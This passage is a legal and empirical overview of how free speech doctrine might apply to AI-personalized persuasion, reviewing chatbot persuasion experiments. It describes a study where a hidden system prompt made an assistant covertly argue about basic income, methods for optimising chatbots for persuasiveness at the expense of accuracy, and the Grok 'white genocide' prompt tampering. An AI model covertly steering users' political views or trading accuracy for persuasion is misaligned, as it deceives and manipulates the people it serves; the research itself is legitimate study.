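# Free expression law and mass-personalized machine persuasion

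## Why speech is protected, and the tests courts use

Mass-personalized machine persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to produce persuasive messages or conversations for very many people, each tailored to its recipient. Free expression law is the set of constitutional and treaty rules that limit what governments may do about speech. Its central texts are the First Amendment in the United States, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights applies to 46 states. The people who worked out the reasons for protecting speech had human speakers in mind, such as a pamphleteer, a newspaper editor or a candidate at a meeting. It is an open question how far those reasons apply to a system that can argue with an entire electorate, one voter at a time. The question is also practical,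 because legislatures have begun to write rules for such systems.

Mass-personalized machine persuasion has three defining features. Each additional message costs almost nothing, because the sender pays for a little computing instead of a canvasser's time. The system tailors each message to its reader, using either purchased data or only what the person has just typed. It can also respond to the reader's particular objections. Bulk mail was already cheap, and good door-to-door salesmen already tailored their pitches and answered objections, but nobody could send a good salesman to every household in the country.

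Deepfakes are fabricated or altered recordings, and they differ from machine persuasion because their harm comes from the false belief that somebody said or did what the recording depicts. A persuasive chatbot can disclose that it is a machine and make only true statements. Feed ranking, the automated ordering of posts on social media, also differs, because a ranking system selects among posts that other people wrote, while a machine persuader composes the argument itself. The legal dispute over ranking is therefore about the rights of editors. Peters, in *Machine Manipulation*, describes how Facebook feeds thousands of signals about a user and a post into hundreds of machine-learning models, which predict such things as whether the user will share the post. A further model turns these predictions into a relevance score. Peters considers this manipulative and would give it less constitutional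 protection than a human editor's choices.

### The marketplace of ideas

The best-known reason for protecting speech is that people are more likely to find the truth when opinions compete openly than when officials choose among them. Mill (1859) gave the classic statement of this argument in *On Liberty*. If a suppressed opinion is true, people lose the chance to correct an error. If it is partly true, only open debate with the accepted view can supply the part that view is missing. Even if it is wholly false, people who never hear the true view challenged come to hold it as a prejudice, without knowing the grounds for it, and eventually lose sight of what it means.

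Mill argued that a government may act on an opinion that could be wrong, but may not stop people from contesting it. He was answering the objection that governments already levy taxes and wage wars on fallible judgment, so they should also be able to forbid opinions they sincerely think harmful. Mill replied that we are justified in acting on an opinion because everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has. A government that forbids opposing opinions therefore loses its reason to be confident in its own.

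Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes brought the idea into American law in a 1919 dissent, excerpted on the National Constitution Center's *Abrams v. United States* page. A group of Russian immigrants had circulated leaflets against sending American troops to Eastern Europe, and the Supreme Court upheld twenty-year sentences. Holmes argued that society does better with "free trade in ideas", and that the best test of an opinion is whether it wins people over against its rivals. He called this theory an experiment and allowed an exception for speech that threatens a danger so immediate that correcting "evil counsels" cannot wait.

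In *Whitney v. California* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld Anita Whitney's conviction for helping to organize a branch of the Communist Party. Justice Louis Brandeis concurred on narrow grounds but wrote that, where there is time to expose falsehood through discussion, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence." Lawyers now call this remedy counterspeech. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government generally may not punish advocacy unless it is directed at causing immediate lawless action and is likely to do so. The National Constitution Center's *Whitney v. California* page traces this modern doctrine to Brandeis's opinion.

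The argument rests on five premises, some of which these writers stated and some of which they took for granted.

1. Listeners can weigh arguments. Mill was no optimist about this. On any matter that is not self-evident, he thought ninety-nine people in a hundred incapable of judging. He relied on the fact that people can correct their mistakes, and he expected debate to benefit the "calmer and more disinterested bystander" more than the partisan.
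2. Truth has some advantage over error. Mill's version is weak. He called the idea that truth always defeats persecution a "pleasant falsehood", and claimed only that people will rediscover a true opinion, over the ages, until one of its reappearances survives. Holmes needed something quicker, because he treated success in the market as the best available test.
3. Rival speech reaches the same listeners. Mill saw hope wherever people have to listen to both sides, and thought that errors harden into prejudice when they attend to only one. Counterspeech likewise does nothing for a listener who never meets it.
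4. Speaking costs enough that the volume of speech says something about support for it. None of the three writers stated this. It is an inference from a world in which a leaflet needed a printer and people willing to hand it out. The nearest thing in the case law is a remark in the Supreme Court's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980), a case about electricity advertising. The justices assumed that a business willing to pay for promotion believes consumers are interested in it, so long as nothing distorts the decision to advertise.
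5. Government is a worse judge than the public. This is a comparison, so it can hold even where the public judges badly. Mill extended it to opinions that officials call harmful and not false, since the usefulness of an opinion is as disputable as its truth.

Whether these premises hold when tailored persuasion is cheap is a separate question. Mill counted sophistry, suppressing facts and misstating the other side's case among the gravest offences in debate, but still thought the law should not intervene. He thought people do these things in good faith so often that one can rarely prove anybody culpable. Because this argument rests on the difficulty of proof, it has less force against an organization that instructs a chatbot in writing to leave out inconvenient facts.

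### Other reasons to protect speech

In *First Amendment Governance*, Dawood (2025) lists truth, democratic self-government and individual autonomy as the principal First Amendment values, and describes a libertarian tradition based on distrust of the state.

On the self-government view, citizens need free discussion because they have to decide how to live together. The philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn concluded from this that not everyone has to speak, so long as everything worth saying gets said. On the autonomy view, speakers express and develop themselves, listeners form their own preferences from what they hear, and a government that filters either treats adults as unable to think for themselves. American courts have mostly focused on the speaker. As Dawood notes, they typically protect listeners' interests only when those interests match the speaker's, and the speaker usually wins a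 conflict. Such a conflict is easy to imagine with machine persuasion, because a sender may want exactly what an informed reader would refuse.

Of the reasons for protecting speech, distrust of the state depends least on listeners' ability to judge arguments. Officials always have an incentive to silence critics, so the rules should suit the worst government a country is likely to get. This reason would hold even if every voter were gullible, since gullible voters need protection from an incumbent who chooses which arguments they hear. The opposing, egalitarian view is that wealthy private speakers can also skew debate and that the state may have to step in so that all sides get a hearing. According to Dawood, the Supreme Court has largely abandoned the egalitarian approach, which leaves listeners protected from the state but exposed to private power.

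### How an American court picks its test

Judges seldom decide a case directly from these justifications. They place the challenged law in a category, which determines the test they apply. The Congressional Research Service's guide *Freedom of Speech* (2024) gives the usual order of questions. Courts ask first whether the government is regulating speech or conduct that expresses nothing, then whether the speech falls into a historically unprotected class, such as fraud or defamation. If the speech is protected, they ask whether it is commercial and whether the law regulates it based on its content.

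A content-based law applies to speech because of its subject or message. If it also favors one side of a debate, it is viewpoint-based. Courts treat viewpoint-based laws as worse and sometimes strike them down without further analysis. Other content-based laws normally face strict scrutiny, which they rarely survive. The government must name a compelling interest, such as national security or the well-being of minors, and point to an actual problem. It must then show that the law is narrowly tailored, which under strict scrutiny requires that no less restrictive option would serve the purpose.

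Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral laws. The government's interest need only be important, but it must be unrelated to suppressing speech. The law may not burden substantially more speech than necessary to serve that interest, though it need not be the least restrictive option. Rules on the time, place or manner of speech must also leave people ample other ways to communicate.

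A Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify that visitors were adults shows how much the choice of test matters. A district court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because parents could install filtering software instead. An appeals court applied rational-basis review, under which almost any conceivable justification suffices, and let the law stand. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), six Supreme Court justices upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that the burden on adults was incidental to a lawful limit on minors. Under that test, Texas did not have to choose the least restrictive means, so the filtering software no longer mattered.

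Courts apply a distinct form of intermediate scrutiny to restrictions on commercial speech, which is speech that proposes a transaction or concerns only the economic interests of speaker and audience. The test comes from Central Hudson, a case about New York's ban on utilities promoting the use of electricity. The state imposed the ban during a fuel shortage in 1973 and kept it after the shortage eased. The Supreme Court struck it down and set out four steps. A court first asks whether the speech concerns lawful activity and is not misleading. If the speech fails this step, the government may ban it. Otherwise, the court asks whether the government's interest is substantial, whether the restriction directly advances that interest, and whether it is more extensive than necessary. Later decisions relaxed the last step to require only a reasonable fit between the restriction and the interest.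 The justices protected advertising less than other speech because sellers know their products well enough to check their claims, and the profit motive makes them hard to deter from advertising.

Those rules concern restrictions on speech. Laws can also require speech, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Free Speech* (2023), such requirements are nearly always content-based because they change what the speaker says. The main exception comes from the Supreme Court's *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio attorney, advertised in newspapers that clients would owe no fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still have to pay certain expenses. Ohio required him to disclose this, and the Court upheld the requirement.

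Under the Zauderer test, a required disclosure must be purely factual and uncontroversial, and must concern the speaker's own product or service. It must also be reasonably related to preventing deception, though some courts accept other purposes, and it must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. This standard is lenient, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), an advocacy group, objects that it gives the government "a cut of commercial advertising for its own priorities". The Congressional Research Service reports that courts disagree over whether the test applies outside advertising, and that a disclosure that does not qualify for it may face intermediate or even strict scrutiny.

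Election law has its own standard for disclosure, called exacting scrutiny. The government must show that the disclosure is substantially related to a sufficiently important interest. The rule must also be narrowly tailored, though it need not be the least restrictive means. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court applied this test and struck down California's requirement that charities report their major donors to the state. According to the Congressional Research Service, the justices found the state's interest too weak and the tailoring too loose in every application of the rule.

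### The European sequence

The first paragraph of Article 10 covers the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information and ideas. The second permits restrictions on three conditions, which the Strasbourg court considers in order once it has found an interference with the right. First, the restriction must have a basis in law that is clear enough for people to foresee its consequences. Second, it must pursue an aim on a closed list, which includes national security, the prevention of crime, the protection of health and the protection of the rights of others. Third, it must be "necessary in a democratic society". This condition decides most of the hard cases, and the court reads it as requiring a pressing social need, supported by relevant and sufficient reasons, and a measure in proportion to the aim.

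The court leaves national authorities some latitude, called the margin of appreciation. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), about the seizure of a schoolbook with a section on sex, the judges reasoned that national authorities are often better placed to judge local needs, subject to European supervision. The margin is narrow for political speech and wide for commercial speech. In *Lingens v. Austria* (1986), the court found that Austria had violated freedom of expression by fining a journalist for criticizing the chancellor. In *markt intern Verlag v. Germany* (1989), it accepted an order that stopped a trade bulletin from repeating criticism of a mail-order firm, although the judges split nine to nine and the president's casting vote decided the case.

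### One notice, two messages

Suppose a legislature requires anyone who tailors a persuasive message with AI to add the sentence "This message was written for you, using data about you."

In the case of a shoe seller's chatbot, the state would defend the notice under Zauderer, and it has a decent case. Whether the system used personal data is a matter of fact, the notice is short, and a buyer might otherwise mistake a tailored pitch for advice everyone gets. The seller's best reply is that the notice describes the advertisement and not the shoes, so it falls outside a test meant for facts about the product or service. If a court agreed, the state would probably have to satisfy Central Hudson, and perhaps strict scrutiny. Even under Central Hudson, it would need evidence that the notice helps buyers. Adding a line about climate policy to the sales pitch would not help the seller much, because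 in Central Hudson the Supreme Court refused to give an advertisement full protection merely because it links a product to a public debate.

If the same system asks for a vote, its message is political, and Zauderer gives the state little support for requiring the notice. The campaign would argue that the state is dictating part of its speech and that strict scrutiny should apply. It would also propose a less restrictive alternative, such as a public archive of campaign messages that leaves the messages themselves unchanged. The state would present the notice as election disclosure and ask for exacting scrutiny. Its chances would depend on how the law is drafted. A duty limited to paid, machine-written messages during a campaign has some chance of being upheld, but a duty on every tailored political message, including one that a volunteer drafts with a chatbot for a neighbor, is much less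 likely to survive.

A state might avoid having its rule treated as content-based by covering every tailored message, whatever its subject. The Supreme Court has treated a sign rule as content-neutral when it depended on the sign's location, even though officials had to read the sign to apply it. Tailoring might be treated similarly because it is a method rather than a topic. This argument is stronger for a limit on tailoring than for a required statement, since the latter dictates the speaker's words regardless of what triggers the requirement.

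The Strasbourg court would apply the same steps to both messages. The statute would have to define "tailored" clearly enough for a sender to know when the duty applies, and protecting the rights of others would be a legitimate aim. For the shoe seller, the court would probably accept plausible national reasons because the margin of appreciation is wide. For the campaign, it would look much harder at whether voters need the notice, how much the notice burdens the speaker, and what the penalty is for omitting it.

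## Experiments in which chatbots argue with people

A government defending a rule on tailored persuasion would have to convince a court that there is a real problem to solve. Much of its evidence would come from survey experiments. Researchers pay people to state their opinion on an issue, exchange typed messages with a chatbot instructed to change it, and then state their opinion again. The researchers randomly assign people to the persuasive chatbot or a comparison group, so they can attribute a difference between the groups to the conversation. The chatbots run on large language models, which learn to write from enormous collections of text.

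### How to read the effect sizes

The experiments report their results in units that look alike but mean different things. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of them, in which people rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. An effect of 9 means that people who argued with a chatbot ended up, on average, 9 points closer to its position on that scale than the comparison group.

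Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, instead counted supporters. They offered five answers, ranging from disagreement to agreement, and then grouped them into support and everything else. An effect of 20 percentage points therefore means 20 more supporters per hundred people. The result depends heavily on how many people start near the dividing line, because a move from indifference to mild support counts as a full conversion, while a move from strong to mild opposition does not count at all.

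Other researchers divide the average change by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. According to *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one open conversation with a chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. The second figure sounds much larger, though both describe the same conversations. Likewise, a chatbot with an effect of 20 percentage points is not necessarily twice as persuasive as one with an effect of 10 points on a scale.

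### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 with British adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The experiments involved 42,357 different people, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participants counting repeats. Each person received one of 707 political statements, rated it and explained the rating in writing. Those in the main group then discussed it with one of 19 models for two to ten turns. The researchers randomly varied which model people talked to, what extra training it had, which strategy it followed and whether it received information about them. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although people could leave after two turns and still be paid. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points.

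Conversations with a chatbot persuaded people more than reading a message from one. A 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people by 2.94 points more. For the larger GPT-4.5, the message moved readers by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.60 points more. When the team questioned people again a month after the first experiment, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

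Developers train a model in two stages. It first learns from large amounts of text, and the computing power used in this stage is the usual measure of its scale. It then goes through post-training, which shapes how it behaves in conversation. When the researchers gave models of different sizes identical post-training, the larger ones were reliably more persuasive. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size made no reliable difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in scale, differed in persuasiveness by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

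The team also tried two ways of post-training models to be more persuasive. In the first, a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In the second, the researchers trained a separate model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Imitation had almost no effect, but the reward model clearly improved the open models, which anyone can download and modify. It made a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A rule that binds only the largest AI companies would therefore not cover some persuasive models.

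The strategies came from earlier research on political persuasion and included telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first asks about the other person's views and listens. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions. The researchers randomized the instructions but not the number of claims, so something else about the fact-heavy conversations may have contributed.

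The following table shows the effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, along with what happened to the accuracy of the chatbots' claims.

| Change to the chatbot | Persuasion, in scale points | Share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power | +1.59 | Higher in larger models with the same post-training |
| Reward model, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
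| Imitation of successful conversations, open models | +0.26 (may be chance) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Instruction to supply facts and evidence | +2.29 | −16 for the March 2025 GPT-4o |
| Information about the listener | +0.43 | – |

### The price in accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 466,769 claims for accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. By this fairly generous standard, 81 percent of the claims were accurate. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their scores agreed closely with the model's, although all the messages came from a single version of GPT-4o.

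The methods that increased persuasion the most tended to lower accuracy. GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o both showed this pattern. In the second experiment, 56 percent of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate when it was told to supply facts, compared with 70 percent otherwise. This may be because a model that has to produce more and more facts runs out of accurate ones. Greater persuasion need not reduce accuracy, however, since greater scale improved both when post-training was the same.

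Chatbots' false claims seem to be more a by-product of making many claims than the source of their persuasiveness. When the researchers told a large open model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, although this test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, false claims also gave no extra advantage once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. If falsehood is only a by-product, a law against false statements would make machine persuasion more accurate without making it much less powerful.

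Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what a sender could achieve by combining the most effective settings. Such a chatbot would move people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they disagreed with it at the start. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30 percent, or almost seven, would be inaccurate. The average conversation they studied contained about one inaccurate claim.

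### Candidates are harder to sell than policies

Most people have never thought much about most of those 707 statements, but they usually have firm opinions about presidential candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that argued for one of the two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. People placed themselves on a scale from 0 for one candidate to 100 for the other.

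In the American experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants, talking for about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, put this at roughly four times the average effect of traditional advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved by a little over two points, and shifts in Canada and Poland averaged about ten points.

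Because a shift on a preference scale may not change a vote, Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election took place that day. In the United States, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after conversations with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after conversations with the pro-Trump chatbot. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. In Canada, the chatbot supporting Pierre Poilievre raised his share by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 points when it was instructed to avoid facts and evidence. That instruction made no clear difference for the chatbot supporting his opponent, Mark Carney.

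Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that these chatbots made less reliable claims when they argued for right-wing positions. This happened even though the chatbots were instructed to stay truthful, so a sender may spread more errors for one side without intending to.

### Chatbots against human persuaders

Whether chatbots change politics depends partly on how they compare with what campaigns already do. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks*, by Chen and colleagues, reported two American experiments with 19,145 participants in total. In the first, from August 2025, some people watched a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, while others discussed the proposal with one of four chatbots. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an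 average of 20.3. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect, at 22.4 points, but even the least persuasive chatbot, xAI's Grok 4, raised support more than the video did.

The evidence on the minimum wage is less direct. A technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page, so the researchers used the video's effect from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. The video's adjusted effect was 5.9 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. Without the adjustment, it was 9.7 points, still smaller than the chatbots' effect.

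The earlier experiment appeared in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). In one test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, showed no advantage over campaign advertisements. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to better models. Findings about persuasion therefore become outdated quickly, and the newest models Chen and colleagues used date from late 2025.

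A chatbot can be more persuasive than a video without arguing better than a person would. The typical conversation lasted seven turns and included 614 words from the chatbot, so it took far more of the voter's attention than a one-minute video. Comparing people and chatbots in the same medium is fairer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four such experiments, with 18,978 conversations, in which chatbots competed against expert persuaders who had strong financial incentives to win. In one of them, the researchers coached elite debaters on the system that had beaten them. They also tested the AI while limiting it to human message length and writing speed. Overall, the paper concludes that the AI was more persuasive than the experts.

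Chen and colleagues also qualified the finding that facts persuade best. They used the same fact-heavy instruction as Hackenburg's team and found no overall benefit. Across their two experiments, the instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made OpenAI's GPT models substantially less so. In the first experiment, only the harm was clear. GPT-4.1's persuasive effect dropped from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, while the gains for Claude and Grok were under one point and well within the margin of error. Newer models may already argue from facts without being told to, which could explain the lack of an overall benefit but not why GPT got worse. Whatever the explanation, a regulator cannot identify the most persuasive chatbots by looking for a particular style of instruction.

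### What personal details add

The best estimate is that personal data add little to machine persuasion, although public concern has focused on them. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalization. They gave the chatbot a person's initial rating and written explanation, trained models on conversations that included personal details such as age, gender, education, party and ideology, and let the reward model use those details when choosing replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, or about 5 percent. No single method added more than one point. The sample was large enough to show that the average gain is real, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64 points.

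*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this, but the two findings are compatible if most of GPT-4's lead over human debaters came from its general ability to argue. In the experiment, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. GPT-4 had a success rate of 64.4 percent when it received personal information about its opponent. People sometimes cite an increase of 81.2 percent in the odds of persuasion, which is the same result, because raising even odds by 81.2 percent gives a probability of 64.4 percent. Both figures compare GPT-4 with a human debater who had no personal information, so they combine the advantage of being GPT-4 with the advantage of knowing the opponent. Hackenburg's team instead compared chatbots that had personal details with chatbots that did not.

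In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had human experts and language models write advertisements for people with particular personality traits. Readers preferred the machine's version 51.1 percent of the time, which is effectively a tie. In a second experiment, the advertisements were not tailored and relied on general appeals, such as authority or the popularity of a product. There, readers chose the machine's version 59.1 percent of the time. Neither experiment shows whether a tailored advertisement sells more than a generic one.

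In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested whether tailoring charity appeals to their readers affects donations. Participants read six short posts from cancer charities and could donate some or all of a ten-cent bonus. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and others were tailored to a different sort of reader. Correct tailoring increased donations in one experiment, and tailoring to the wrong reader reduced them in the other. A sender with bad data could therefore do worse with tailored posts than with generic ones. In both experiments, posts by GPT-4.5 raised more than posts by people, but the absolute differences were small.

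Other experiments found mostly weak evidence that personalization makes AI more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages customized to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. The texts that GPT-4 tailored to individual profiles changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. Extra training on persuasive arguments made a different model more effective, by 0.30 standard deviations. In the Polish election experiment, Lin and colleagues found no significant difference in vote choice when the chatbot did not personalize, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

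Some of the disagreement probably comes from what researchers measure. Several of the favorable studies asked readers to rate messages, and people may find a tailored message more convincing without changing their minds. The type of personal information used may also matter. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) discusses the view that personality traits and moral values are more useful than age or party. Hackenburg's models received mainly demographic and political details, so the result does not rule out a larger effect from a detailed psychological profile.

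### Fitting the message to a profile, or answering what someone says

Any competent chatbot answers what a person has just typed, and doing so doesn't require the stored data needed to tailor a message to a profile, such as a voter file or a purchase history.

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments mostly test the use of profiles. Even the chatbots without personal details could read people's objections and respond, so the 0.43 points measure what a profile adds to an already responsive conversation. The effect of replying is harder to isolate. Conversation beat a fixed message by roughly three points or more, but it also took longer and left room for more claims. In smaller experiments with earlier models, Argyle and colleagues found that interaction had no clear advantage over a generic message. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories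 by about 20 percent for two months, but that figure does not separate the effect of tailoring from that of the arguments' quality. To isolate the effect of replying, researchers would need to compare conversations of equal length, with equal numbers of claims, in which only some chatbots respond to what people say.

A law forbidding campaigns to use personal data would prevent their chatbots from using a person's profile, but the chatbots could still hold a conversation, which current evidence suggests produces most of the persuasive effect. There might still be good reasons for such a law, including privacy.

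Microtargeting also involves using data to choose whom to contact, which these experiments do not test because the researchers assigned people at random. In Hackenburg's data, the average conversation moved people who initially disagreed by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for everyone. A campaign might gain far more by using its files to find persuadable opponents than by rewording its arguments for each voter.

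### What a paid conversation can show

These experiments give good evidence that a conversation with a chatbot can change what people say they think. They are particularly useful for comparing strategies. Paid volunteers may be more or less persuadable than the general public, but a strategy that works better on them will probably work better on other people too. Hackenburg and colleagues found nearly the same results after weighting their sample to match the British population by age, sex and education.

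These experiments are less informative about elections. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the candidate experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that the effects may not carry over to real political settings. Some participants may have reported a change because they thought the researchers wanted one. Nobody checked how participants eventually voted. They also heard from only one chatbot, whereas in a campaign the other side would have its own.

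Another difference is that voters who know a campaign runs a chatbot may trust it less. In an experiment in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they believed it was politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short general warning before the conversation offers some protection. Experiments with a neutral-looking chatbot may therefore overstate how persuasive an openly partisan one could be.

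The largest difference between the survey and the real world is that participants were paid to talk about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues consider it unclear whether many people would do so voluntarily, and their estimates apply only once a persuasive conversation is under way. When a chatbot could argue about a policy only if it came up naturally in everyday use, eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by just 0.034 standard deviations, according to *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

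## Eight weeks of covert persuasion in everyday chatbot use

The company behind a popular chatbot does not need to pay people to talk to it. It can change what the chatbot tells all its users by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything. In May 2025, somebody at Elon Musk's company xAI did this to Grok, the chatbot on Musk's social network X. Euronews (2025) reported that Grok began posting claims about a "genocide" of white South Africans in reply to questions about video games, baseball and a streaming service. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The replies stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok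 and the age of adversarial AI*.

Grok changed the subject so clumsily that users noticed at once. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested how much a company could influence users' political views with a more discreet instruction.

### The assistant and its hidden instruction

In the summer of 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 of them enrolled to use a custom-built assistant. It worked much like a commercial chatbot, with web search and voice conversations. The default model was DeepSeek V3.2, and users could switch to the more capable Claude Sonnet 5. For the first four weeks, participants got used to the assistant and earned small payments for tasks such as planning a trip.

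In August, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. The 1,422 people in the covert group used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached. The 1,106 people in the control group and the 632 in the third group used the same assistant without that instruction. Everyone used their assigned assistant for eight weeks and earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations on any subject. In the final survey, people in the third group had one conversation with a chatbot that argued directly against their view of basic income, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

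For a person who opposed basic income, the hidden instruction described the model as a proponent. The model was to watch for conversations that already touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare, mention basic income in passing, and add "one or two sentences" in its favor. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only if a natural opening arose. For supporters of basic income, the instruction described the model as an opponent, and the added sentences were to argue against the policy. A second model checked whether each insertion sounded natural, and the platform deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced before the user saw them.

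The researchers picked basic income to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have settled views on it, politicians in both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and everyday questions about work and money give a chatbot openings to bring it up. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it, as a possible answer to the unemployment their products may cause.

### How far opinions moved

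In the final survey, 2,566 people answered three questions about basic income, each on a five-point scale. The ranges in the table are 95 percent confidence intervals, which show roughly which effects are compatible with the data.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
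| Shift in attitude, in points on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical number of words about basic income per conversation that raised it | 54 | 212 |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It counts as statistically significant because the researchers had committed in advance to a one-sided test, which checks only for movement in the intended direction. The yes-or-no question treats support for the payment as a vote in an imaginary referendum. On that question, the data are compatible with both no effect and a shift of three points, enough to decide many close elections. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect and no sign of one building up.

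Timing may explain part of the tenfold gap between overt and covert persuasion. People in the overt group answered the questions right after their conversation, while people in the covert group might have last heard about basic income weeks earlier. The researchers planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how long the overt effect lasted. In an unplanned analysis of people whose conversations had offered an opening to bring up basic income within a day of the survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall covert effect but less than a third of the overt effect.

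### Few openings, and little said in them

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then changed the platform for all three groups, adding an economics story to a daily news digest and suggesting economic topics on the home page. This nearly doubled the share, but 40 percent of the covert group still never encountered the topic. The assistant raised it in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations. It sometimes mentioned basic income without really taking its assigned side, particularly when it was supposed to argue against the policy, so 44 percent of the group ever heard the intended argument.

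Other political topics would have offered even fewer opportunities for persuasion. Economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.7 percent for the war in Iran, 0.3 percent for immigration and 0.04 percent for abortion.

Limited exposure explains only part of the weak result. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136, on people who heard the intended argument because of the hidden instruction, assuming that the instruction did not affect anyone else. The instruction's failure to reach half the group therefore halved the effect, but even the people it reached moved only about a fifth as far as those in the overt conversation. A couple of sentences in a reply about household budgets make a much weaker argument than several minutes spent on the issue. An assistant that says more about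 basic income, or brings it up more often, is also harder to keep covert.

More exposure did not visibly increase persuasion either. The researchers used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings they would give the assistant. The third of the covert group with the most predicted openings received the intended argument 1.87 times on average, compared with 0.78 times for the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no more than those of the lower third. Both averages are low, so we can't infer from this what twenty mentions would do.

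### When the conversation is about the issue

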